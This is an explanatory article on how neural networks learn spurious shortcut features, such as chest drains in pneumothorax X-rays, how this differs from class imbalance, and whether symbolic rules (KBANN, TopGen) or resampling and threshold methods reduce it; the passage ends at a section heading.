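# Training neural networks with symbolic rules to reduce reliance on spurious correlations

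## Shortcut features, rare classes and symbolic rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights using labelled examples. An algorithm called gradient descent compares the network's output with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure does not distinguish features that make the label true from features that happen to accompany it in the training data. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not reflect what makes the label true. A shortcut feature is one that a network relies on because of such a link.

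Neural-symbolic (also written neurosymbolic) learning trains networks on human-readable rules as well as examples, and some of its advocates expect the rules to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (2023) makes that claim for a network that models learners' computational thinking. Whether such claims are correct depends on what a shortcut is, how a network learns it, and what kind of test would show that the network no longer relies on it.

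*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part supplies, but it adds none once the model is in use. The definition therefore depends on both the training data and the data the model is used on, so a feature can be a legitimate predictor in one hospital and a shortcut in another.

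### How training picks up a shortcut: chest drains

Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already been treated. A network that relies on the tube will do well on these images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that such a network might miss patients in an emergency department because they have no tube yet.

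Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a controlled version of the problem from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In their 2,307 training images, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. An image is "aligned" if drain and disease are both present or both absent, and "misaligned" otherwise. They trained a DenseNet, a standard image network, ten times and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC averaged 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.226 on misaligned ones. So on misaligned images, the network usually scored a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax higher than a patient with an undrained pneumothorax.

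The training loss partly explains this. For a yes/no task, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If p is the network's probability of disease and y is the label (1 or 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is p − y. Each image's effect on the weights is therefore proportional to the network's error on that image. At the start of training, p is near 0.5, so the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.5 for every image.

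Now suppose that the two classes are equally common, that a share q of the images is aligned, and that the network has so far learned only to detect drains, which are much easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Its best prediction is p = q when it finds a drain and p = 1 − q when it does not. Aligned images then push with strength 1 − q and misaligned images with strength q, so the average push towards the true sign of disease is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). This is 0.375 for q = 0.75, or three quarters of the initial push, but only about 0.02 for q = 0.99. A stronger spurious correlation therefore leaves less error from which the network can learn the true sign of disease.

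Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified (linearised) network, that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to another. In the paper's small demonstration with points in a plane, a slight shift of the points made it just possible to separate the classes along the horizontal axis. The network then ignored the vertical axis altogether, even with longer training, the usual regularisers or a different optimiser.

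LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, removed the linearisation. In their model, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR function), while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the correlation holds and to 0 on examples where it fails, even with enough data to learn XOR alone. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, they have only preliminary evidence of a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar order with coloured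 handwritten digits, where the network learns the colour at once and the digit becomes dominant only later.

A shortcut can also dominate a network's output when the network has learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen rescaled the scores of their trained DenseNet separately for patients with and without drains, which brought the AUC to about 0.73 on both aligned and misaligned images. A network that had learned only to detect drains could not have reached that AUC. This correction requires knowing at test time whether each patient has a drain.

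### Ordinary and shifted test sets

Networks are normally tested on a random part of the data set aside before training. This test set has the same correlations as the training data, including the spurious ones. With the 75% alignment above, a network that only detects drains would be right on about 75% of both the training images and the test images. The matching accuracies would look reassuring even though the network relies on a spurious correlation.

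Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the same thing with a toy task. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A test set that deliberately differs from the training data, like this second one, is called a shifted test set. It can expose a shortcut only if the difference breaks the correlation that the shortcut relies on.

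Researchers who cannot construct such a set often compare subgroups of an existing one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without, and cites an earlier result of 0.94 against 0.77 on a different collection. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than Kina and Petersen's four-way design because cases with drains may also be more obvious. They also depend on accurate drain labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a gap of only 0.028 for a medical vision-language model. However, of the five images they inspected by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

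Data from another hospital is a natural choice of shifted test set. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such data exposed COVID-19 detectors' reliance on shortcuts, but they warn that external data alone cannot rule shortcuts out. For example, doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains, so the correlation between drain and disease also holds at the new hospital. Whoever builds a test for this kind of shortcut has to suspect it first.

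### A rare class is a different fault

Many data sets have a second defect, class imbalance, in which one class has far fewer examples than the other. People often confuse the two defects because both produce a network that fails on a small group of cases. Either can occur without the other, as these invented counts for two sets of 1,000 X-rays show.

| | Set A, drain | Set A, no drain | Set B, drain | Set B, no drain |
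|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 450 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| No pneumothorax | 50 | 450 | 190 | 760 |

Set A has 500 cases of each class, so neither is rare, but the drain alone predicts the label correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases. In Set B, only 50 patients have a pneumothorax, but it is equally common among patients with a drain (10 of 200) and without one (40 of 800), so the drain does not help predict it.

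Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the distinction into a formula. They describe an input x by its core features c and an attribute a, such as the drain, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of label y as a product:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

A spurious correlation distorts the middle factor, and class imbalance distorts the last. Real data sets can have one problem without the other. Of the twelve data sets in the benchmark, a set of cat and dog photographs has a spurious correlation but no class imbalance, while a set of clinical notes for predicting death has class imbalance but no spurious correlation. Several others have both.

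A pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues gives the cleanest experimental separation of shortcut learning from the effect of rarity. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the systems. When the rate was 5% in each system, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital system. When it was 9.9% in one and 0.1% in the other, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. Pneumonia was equally rare in both training groups, so rarity cannot explain the change; the network had learned to recognise the hospital. The third system supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.641 figure has a wide margin of error (0.552 to 0.730).

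Shortcut learning and class imbalance interact. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes/no feature that is present half the time. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of the rare class is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 for ten examples. An image has thousands of candidate features, so a few will take the same value in all ten examples by chance. A model can learn from the many common-class examples that most of these features are irrelevant, but not if the feature seldom occurs in that class, as with a copyright tag. For the same reason, Hackstein and Bender argue, giving rare examples more weight can improve the decision boundary without removing the shortcut.

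### Accuracy, recall, precision and AUC

The two faults show up in different measurements. Suppose a network examines 100 patients, ten of whom have a pneumothorax, with these results:

| | Network answers "pneumothorax" | Network answers "no pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 4 |
| No pneumothorax | 9 | 81 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (6 + 81) / 100, or 87%. Recall is the share of a class's members that the network identifies, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the cases the network assigns to a class that actually belong to it, here 6 of 15, or 40%.

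A program that always answers "no pneumothorax" is 90% accurate on the same patients, three points better than the network, but its recall is zero. In the real test data that Pedersen and colleagues drew from a Spanish hospital, 82 of 21,770 images showed a pneumothorax, so the same program would be 99.6% accurate.

Calculating AUC requires the network's scores as well as its final answers. Pairing each of the 10 diseased patients with each of the 90 healthy ones gives 900 pairs, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The table shows that the diseased patient scores higher in 6 × 81 = 486 pairs and lower in 4 × 9 = 36. The other 378 depend on the scores, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96. The program that always gives the same answer ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5. Since AUC ignores the threshold at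 which a score becomes a "yes", a network can have a good AUC and still perform poorly in practice. In the study by Zech and colleagues, one network had an AUC of 0.815 at the third hospital system, but its precision there was 1.3% when the threshold was set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases.

Recall reveals when a model neglects a rare class, but on an ordinary test set it does not reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. In Set A above, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" has accuracy, recall and precision of 90% each, and all three drop to 50% on a test set with equal numbers in the four cells. A gain in recall on a random split is therefore poor evidence that a method has removed a spurious correlation.

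### Symbolic rules and Horn clauses

A symbolic rule is a human-readable logical statement about the domain. The simplest kind is propositional: it combines statements that are either true or false by means of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Much of the work on rules in networks uses a restricted form, the Horn clause, which in its usual version draws one conclusion from a list of conditions that must all hold. Three Horn clauses for the X-ray task, much simplified, might read:

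```
pneumothorax       if  air_outside_lung
air_outside_lung   if  lung_edge_visible and area_beyond_edge_blank
lung_edge_visible  if  thin_white_line and line_follows_chest_wall
```

Given a thin white line that follows the chest wall and a blank area beyond it, a program can work upwards from the last line to the first and conclude "pneumothorax". In logical notation, "A if B and C" is the same as "A, or not B, or not C", and a Horn clause is any series of statements joined by "or" in which at most one is not negated. A rule with "or" in its condition can be split into several Horn clauses. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, which becomes two Horn clauses with the same conclusion. A rule with "or" in its conclusion, such as "this line is a lung edge or a fold of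 skin", cannot be written as Horn clauses in this way. The set of rules that an expert supplies for a task is called its domain theory, and it may be incomplete or partly wrong.

### The argument for adding rules

If every pneumothorax case in a training set has a drain and no other case does, "look for the drain" and "look for the lung edge" give identical answers on every example, and no loss computed from the labels can distinguish between them. More data of the same kind would not help. Geirhos and colleagues write that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", so what a model learns always depends on some assumption as well, whether or not anyone chose it. A radiologist's rule supplies an assumption based on knowledge obtained elsewhere. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) requires, in its definition of the field, that the prior knowledge exist before training and separately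 from the data.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a true rule is not enough. The three clauses above do not mention drains, and a network can agree with all of them on the training images while still relying on the drain. Training has to make the network depend on the rule and on the intended meaning of its terms, because a network can also satisfy the rules with the wrong meanings, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, note that experts' rules take much labour to write, that rules learned automatically can themselves reflect spurious correlations, and that many systems assume a rule holds everywhere when the environment may change. Outside information can also come from labelling each image for the presence of a drain, and Kina and Petersen's repair relies on such labels.

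Drawing on the stages that *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) distinguishes and the patterns that Oneto and colleagues describe, one can list the places where a rule may enter:

- In the training data, a rule can generate additional examples or supply missing labels.
- In the network's structure, a designer can turn each rule into units and connections before training begins.
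- In the training loss, a penalty can grow with the degree to which the network's predictions violate a rule.
- In the training targets, a "teacher" model that obeys the rules can produce answers for a "student" network to imitate.
- In the choice of features, a rule can name parts of the input that should not matter, and training can penalise the network for depending on them.
- In the computation of the answer, the network can recognise the concepts that the rules name and leave a logic program to derive the label from them.
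- After training, rules can check or correct the output of a finished network, which leaves whatever it has learned unchanged.

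## Rules built into the network's structure and starting weights

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) builds a domain theory, which is a set of rules about the task, into a network's units, links and starting weights, so that the untrained network already gives the same answers as the rules. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, tested it on DNA sequences, and other researchers have since used it on data about students. The idea of wiring logical statements into simple units dates from the 1940s. KBANN added training on examples, so that the data could correct the rules.

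Towell and Shavlik also expected the method to help with shortcuts, because the translated rules identify the features that probably matter. They wrote that this "addresses problems such as spurious correlations, irrelevant features" and the limitless number of features that could describe any object. Whether it does depends on the details of the translation.

### The seven steps

KBANN accepts propositional Horn clauses, extended so that conditions may be negated, as long as no chain of rules leads back to its own starting point. Each statement in the rules becomes a unit, which holds a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true) called its activation. Observed facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. The program builds the network in seven steps:

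1. Rewrite alternatives. If several rules share a conclusion, each rule with more than one condition gets an intermediate conclusion of its own. "A if B and C" and "A if D and E" become "A if A1", "A1 if B and C", "A if A2" and "A2 if D and E".
2. Map the rules to units and links, with weights that make the network reproduce the rules' answers.
3. Number the levels. A unit's level is the length of the longest path from it down to an input.
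4. Add hidden units, if the user asks for them, at levels that the user chooses. They leave room for intermediate conclusions that the rules lack.
5. Add input units for features that appear in no rule but that an expert believes are relevant.
6. Add links of weight zero between all units on neighbouring levels that do not yet have a link.
7. Perturb every weight and bias by a small random number. This is too small to change the network's answers, but it stops identical units from receiving identical updates for ever.

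The first step keeps a unit from activating on a mix of conditions from different rules. Suppose Y follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed into one unit with equal weights, any threshold low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate the unit would also let 1, 4 and 7 activate it.

### Weight settings

A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its link, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold called the bias. It then passes the result, x, through the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 1 when x is large and positive and close to 0 when x is large and negative. KBANN uses one weight, w, throughout:

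- For a conjunction ("and") with P conditions that are not negated, each of those links has weight w, each link from a negated condition has weight −w, and the bias is (P − ½)w.
- For a disjunction ("or"), each link has weight w and the bias is w/2.

Towell and Shavlik chose w = 4 because it worked well in their trials. For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", P is 3, so the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10. When the rule's conditions are met, B, C and D contribute 12 and E contributes nothing, so x = 2 and the activation of A is about 0.88. If only D is false, the sum falls to 8, so x = −2 and the activation is about 0.12. The result is the same if B, C, D and E are all true, because E subtracts 4.

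These soft versions of "true" and "false" weaken as they pass up a chain of rules. If a conjunction of two conditions receives 0.88 from each instead of 1, then x = 7.05 − 6 = 1.05 and its activation is only 0.74.

### Training

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient for every weight in a layered network, then refines the weights on labelled examples. A KBANN network's outputs start close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. This is a problem for squared error, the usual loss at the time, because its gradient with respect to the raw score is (p − y) × p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) almost vanishes when p is near 0 or 1. For a true case to which the rules give p = 0.01, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.01. With cross-entropy, the gradient is p − y, which has a magnitude of 0.99 in the same case. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, and found that it shortened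 training and improved results on new examples.

By default, training may change every weight. The user can exempt a rule by declaring it "definitional". The rule's unit then receives links only from the rule's conditions, and the weights on those links stay fixed.

### The promoter test

Both main tests treat DNA as a string of the letters A, G, C and T. A promoter is a short stretch just before a gene, to which a protein called RNA polymerase binds. Each example has 57 letters, with four input units per letter, and the network has to distinguish promoters from other DNA. Michiel Noordewier compiled the rules from the biological literature. In outline, with positions counted from the start of the gene's transcription, they are:

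```
promoter  if  contact and conformation
contact   if  minus_35 and minus_10
minus_35  if  the letters from position -36 on are TTGACA   (or one of three other patterns)
minus_10  if  the letters from position -13 on are TATAAT   (or one of three other patterns)
```

Conformation, which concerns the twist of the DNA, also has four alternative patterns. Every letter of a pattern must match, which is so strict that the rules reject all 106 examples in the data set. Since 53 of these are promoters, the rules' accuracy is 50%.

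The test used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which a method trains on 105 sequences, classifies the remaining one, and repeats this for each sequence. In results published in 1990, KBANN misclassified 4 of the 106. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation, misclassified 8. A biologist's hand-made filters made 12 errors, a nearest-neighbour method 13 and a decision tree 19.

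For the 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik used eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights, which meant training 11,660 networks. They averaged the outputs over the starting weights and counted a sequence as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of the orderings. This procedure always lowers the error count. KBANN again beat every method that learned from examples alone, and they report 99.5% confidence in the difference.

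That figure overstates how firm the result is. The repetitions reuse the same 106 sequences, so they show that training gives stable results, but not how the methods would compare on other promoters. In the 1990 counts, KBANN and the ordinary network differ by four sequences. Even if the two disagreed only on those four, the result would have a one in sixteen chance of occurring if the methods were equally accurate, the same as getting four heads in four coin tosses.

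The advantage is more convincing when examples are scarce. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 sequences for testing and trained both networks on growing subsets of the other 80. After training on the smallest subsets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's; after training on all 80, about four points lower. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

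### The splice-junction test

*Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik) introduced the second task, which is to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that the cell keeps when it makes a protein and those it removes. The data set has 3,190 sequences of 60 letters. About a quarter have a boundary from kept to removed DNA at the centre, a quarter have the opposite boundary, and half have neither. The 23 rules classify 61% of the sequences correctly, mostly by labelling them "neither". They identify 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

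Here the rules helped only while data were scarce. On small training sets, KBANN again led by about 20 points, but with the largest set, of roughly 2,400 examples, it was two points worse than the ordinary network. With 900 examples, KBANN was slightly ahead under the majority procedure but 1.2 points behind on a simple average. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules give the network little initial structure because they contain few intermediate conclusions, and that the starting weights may keep the network near the experts' solution even when the data support a better one.

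### Where the gain comes from

Towell and Shavlik ran two further experiments on the promoter data to separate the effects of the layout and the choice of features. In the first, they kept KBANN's layout but replaced its starting weights with random ones. The resulting network did significantly worse than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network, so the layout alone does not explain the gain.

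In the second, they took an ordinary network, connected its hidden units only to the letters that appear in the rules, and then restored the missing links at random, 5% at a time. The network made more errors than a fully connected one when no links were restored, but fewer when 5% were. It did best at 15%, though still significantly worse than KBANN. Connecting the network to the right letters therefore accounts for part of KBANN's advantage. Towell and Shavlik attribute the rest to the combination of layout and weights, which supplies ready-made intermediate conclusions such as minus_10.

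Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned a trained network back into rules to find out what it had learned. Their algorithm, MofN, looks for conditions of the form "at least M of these N statements are true". For each unit, it groups links with similar weights, sets each link's weight to its group's average, and deletes groups that do not affect whether the unit is active. It then retrains the biases and writes out what remains as rules.

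In their example, a unit has three incoming links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. If the bias is 11, any two of the strong links exceed it (12.2), but one strong link and all four weak ones do not (10.5). The weak links make no difference, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of these 3".

The rules that MofN extracted from the promoter networks were about as accurate as the networks. The main differences from the original rules were that the conformation condition had disappeared and that a partial match with a pattern was often enough.

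Ortega made these two changes by hand, without a network, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, a note in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. Ortega deleted the conformation condition and then lowered the number of letters that had to match in each remaining pattern.

| Letters that must match | Promoters found (of 53) | False alarms (of 53) | Accuracy |
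|---|---|---|---|
| All, original rules | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| All, conformation deleted | 4 | 0 | 53.8% |
| All but one | 25 | 0 | 73.6% |
| All but two | 47 | 1 | 93.4% |
| All but three | 53 | 16 | 84.9% |
| All but four | 53 | 44 | 58.5% |

Allowing two mismatches gives 7 errors in 106, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 98%. In a KBANN network, this would change only the biases, which for a six-letter pattern would fall from 5.5 × 4 = 22 to 3.5 × 4 = 14. Ortega also let the number of required letters vary by pattern and tried all 388,800 combinations. Twelve of them reached 97.2% accuracy, and a randomly chosen combination averaged 76.5%.

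Ortega found the setting that gave 93.4% by looking at all 106 sequences, so that figure is not a result on held-out data. The case for dropping conformation and counting partial matches also rested partly on what KBANN and a similar program had learned from the same data, although an expert also supported dropping conformation. In a fairer test, a program chose the number of permitted mismatches from training examples alone. This version averaged 88.7% accuracy on test sequences after 10 training examples and 92.5% after 85. KBANN's accuracy with 80 training examples was also 92.5%.

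A program that adjusts a single number therefore did about as well as a network with some 3,000 links. Most of the gain over the original rules came from information already in the rules, which an overly strict reading had hidden. *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* (Donoho and Rendell, 1995) describes the general problem that a form that suits an expert's first theory may not suit an improved one.

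### Deliberately damaged rules

Towell and Shavlik also tested how wrong the promoter rules could be and still help. They randomly added, dropped or negated individual conditions and added or deleted whole rules, then trained KBANN with the altered rules.

Negating conditions did the most harm. KBANN did worse than an ordinary network once about 30% of the conditions were negated. It tolerated the deletion of up to 10% of the rules. Adding irrelevant conditions had little effect, and KBANN still did better than the ordinary network with one added for every two original conditions. Adding superfluous rules had hardly any effect, but this was a weak test because the invented rules had four conditions on average. Each would match only about one sequence in 256, so most of them probably never applied to any example. Towell and Shavlik advise experts to include any rule that might be useful but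 leave out anything plainly false.

Randomly negating a rule's condition makes it disagree with the training labels, which provides a signal to correct it. The error that matters most for shortcuts is a rule that encodes the shortcut itself, because it agrees with most of the labels. For example, if an expert supplied the rule "pneumothorax if chest_drain" for a collection in which most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, the labels would provide little signal to weaken it.

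### How a shortcut can return

In their 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik proposed that KBANN is effective because its starting weights select the important features, which would also reduce the harm from spurious correlations. They wrote that they could not devise a direct test of this, so they used the experiment with missing links instead. That experiment measured accuracy on a random split, where a network is not penalized for using a shortcut.

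The translation still allows the network to learn to use features outside the rules. Step 5 can add features that appear in no rule, step 6 links them to the rest of the network, and step 4 can add hidden units with no assigned meaning. A link with a starting weight of zero can still change during training, because backpropagation computes its gradient as the error signal at the receiving unit multiplied by the activation of the sending unit. The link's current weight is not a factor in that product.

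An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the X-rays of Set A, where 90% of the pneumothorax cases and 10% of the others have a drain. A single rule says "pneumothorax if thin_white_line, line_follows_chest_wall and area_beyond_edge_blank", and KBANN adds a link of weight zero from "drain" to the output. The output is 0.88 when the rule holds and 0.12 when one condition fails. The average of (y − p) over the images, counting only those with a drain, gives the first push on the drain link:

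| Starting point | Push towards using the drain |
|---|---|
| No rule, every output 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Rule right for 80% of each class, with or without a drain | 0.11 |
| Rule right for every image | 0.05 |

An imperfect rule thus halves how strongly training initially favors the shortcut, and a perfect rule cuts it to a quarter. Training also adjusts the rule's weights, so the network's final reliance on the rule and the shortcut depends on how much of the remaining error each can remove. In a deeper domain theory, the new link would run to a first-level unit, such as lung_edge_visible. That unit would then respond partly to drains, so its name would no longer describe what it detects.

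Towell and Shavlik had already seen a version of this in their 1993 paper, in tests on the MONKS problems, which are artificial tasks with 432 possible examples and known correct rules. They altered the rules before giving them to KBANN. In some trials the trained network was right on every training example but wrong on others, and they blamed "spurious correlations among lowly weighted links". Their evidence was that MofN, which deletes such links, nearly always recovered the correct rules from fewer examples than the network needed. These correlations arose by chance in small samples, so they would fade with more data, unlike the correlation between drains and disease. But they entered the network through the weak links that KBANN adds.

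The same tests show that a bad rule-based start can be worse than none. With 7 of 15 altered versions of the second MONKS problem, the rule-based network could not learn even its training examples, although an ordinary network reliably learned the task from 47% of the data.

The promoter data may also contain a shortcut. All 53 non-promoters come from one fragment of DNA about 1,500 letters long, which OpenML, an online collection of data sets, describes as part of T7, a virus that infects the bacterium E. coli. Each non-promoter has 57 letters, for a total of 3,021, so they must overlap. The promoters come from a published compilation. Any difference in letter frequencies between the two sources would help to predict the label without revealing anything about where RNA polymerase binds. Each held-out sequence comes from the same source as the training sequences of its class, so the error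 counts cannot show whether a network used that difference.

The extracted rules refer only to the minus_35 and minus_10 regions, which suggests that the network does not rely on a strong shortcut elsewhere in the sequence. It could still rely on a weak one, because MofN deletes groups of weak links, and a shortcut spread over many of them could disappear from the printed rules but remain in the network. The rules also match the network least well when it is wrong. On the splice-junction training examples, they agreed with the network 95% of the time when it was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong.

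### Keeping the network close to the rules

Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty for departing from the starting weights. It adds this term to the training loss:

λ × Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the starting value of a weight, the sum runs over the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to keep trained networks readable, and none of the experiments in the 1994 paper used it. Added links start with weights close to zero, so the penalty discourages their growth, but each weight's term levels off below λ. A change of 1 in a weight adds 0.5λ, and a change of 4 adds 0.94λ. The penalty therefore most strongly discourages shortcuts that need small changes to many links. A shortcut that needs one strong link, such as the one from "drain", adds at most λ, and once that link has grown, the penalty barely discourages further growth.

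Definitional rules are stricter because no links can be added to their units. If every unit were definitional, the network could not use features outside the rules, but it also could not correct the rules. The original promoter rules, if fixed this way, would still find none of the 53 promoters. Freezing only some units preserves their meaning, but the network can still learn a shortcut through the others.

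### TopGen and missing rules

KBANN can adjust its rules but cannot add new ones, because training creates no new units. Opitz and Shavlik illustrate this limit in *Connectionist Theory Refinement* with a small domain theory from which they left out one rule. Even after training on every possible example, the network could not fully learn the correct answers. In *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, they also warn that when rules are missing, training can corrupt rules that were correct at the start, as the network changes them to compensate for the missing ones.

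Their program TopGen adds the missing units. It trains a KBANN network, then counts how often each unit is wrongly inactive and how often it is wrongly active on the training examples. If an "or" unit is too often inactive, TopGen adds a new unit that can also activate it. If an "and" unit is too often inactive, TopGen places a new "or" unit above it, which either the old unit or a new one can activate. If a unit is too often active, TopGen adds new conditions. It trains each enlarged network, scores it on examples set aside from the training data, and continues from the best one.

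Opitz and Shavlik compared TopGen with KBANN and with REGENT, a later program that also recombines parts of different networks, on three DNA tasks. REGENT made 33% fewer errors than KBANN on an enlarged promoter data set, 22% fewer on splice junctions and 12% fewer on ribosome-binding sites. On the same tasks, it made 21%, 17% and 10% fewer errors than TopGen, which implies that TopGen made about 15%, 6% and 2% fewer than KBANN.

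TopGen cannot distinguish a missing rule from a shortcut. It adds units where the network makes errors on the training data, and a unit added as a new alternative starts with links to every input. If a unit that detects drains corrects those errors, it will also improve the score on the held-out examples, because they contain the same spurious correlation.

Opitz and Shavlik recognise that a domain theory can be "malicious", meaning that it promotes spurious correlations in the data. They suggest starting from random networks in that case, and recommend running REGENT with and without the theory to see whether it helps. If that comparison uses ordinary held-out data, a malicious theory could appear to help.

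## Resampling, reweighting and threshold changes

The DNA tests mainly compared KBANN with an ordinary network trained on the same examples. A user without a domain theory could also resample the training examples, reweight them in the loss, or change the score threshold for a "yes" output. None of these methods requires an expert to write rules, so a rule-based model should outperform them before anyone attributes a gain to its rules. Most of them only compensate for a rare class, but a few also reduce reliance on a shortcut if someone can label it.

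### Balancing the classes

Set B, the invented set of 1,000 X-rays in which disease is rare, has 50 pneumothorax cases and 950 other images. Random undersampling keeps the 50 cases and 50 randomly chosen other images, and discards the remaining 900. Random oversampling repeats each case until there are 19 copies, or 950 in all. Class weights leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on each case by 19. Over a full pass through the data, 19 copies and a weight of 19 produce the same total gradient.

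Reweighting can lose its effect in a large network. Once the network fits every training example, the loss on each is close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight of 19 still leaves it close to zero. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which weighting made little difference without regularisation, which here means any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

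SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), published in 2002, creates new rare-class examples instead of repeating old ones. It picks a rare example x, then picks one of the five rare examples nearest to it, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

new point = x + u × (neighbour − x)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a table describes each patient by age, blood oxygen in percent, and whether they have a chest drain (1) or not (0). If x is (60, 92, 1), the neighbour is (68, 88, 1) and u is 0.25, the new patient is (62, 91, 1).

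Interpolation works poorly for images, because the point halfway between two X-rays looks like a double exposure. An autoencoder can avoid this problem. Its encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers (its code), and its decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A program can then create a new example by altering the code of a real rare example, or interpolating between two codes, and decoding the result.

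Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2025) warn in *Deep Learning Meets Oversampling* that autoencoders and similar generators take a lot of computation to train, may overfit and are hard to interpret. They instead train small networks alongside the classifier to determine which examples to use, how many neighbours to consider and how to combine them.

### Moving the threshold

Training on balanced classes multiplies the predicted odds of the rare class by (1 − π)/π, where π is that class's share of the original data, assuming that the model estimates probabilities correctly. For Set B, π is 0.05, so the factor is 19. A patient with a 10% chance of pneumothorax has odds of 1 to 9. After balancing, the odds are 19 to 9, and the predicted probability is 68%. The usual 50% threshold is then equivalent to a 5% threshold for a model trained on the original data, so the user could have lowered the threshold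 instead of balancing the classes.

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, also argue that SMOTE in effect changes the class weights, and that it may distort the shape of the rare class. They add that moving the threshold does not change the model and is easy to undo. They suggest choosing the threshold by capacity. For example, a hospital that can scan 50 patients a day would set it so that the model flags about 50 a day. They found that a method that included this limit in training did better than moving the threshold afterwards.

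*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) proves more generally that adding synthetic rare examples is equivalent to a class weight plus an error term, which vanishes only if the synthetic examples have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. It would take experiments to find out how much this matters for a particular model and a few hundred examples.

### The evidence on SMOTE

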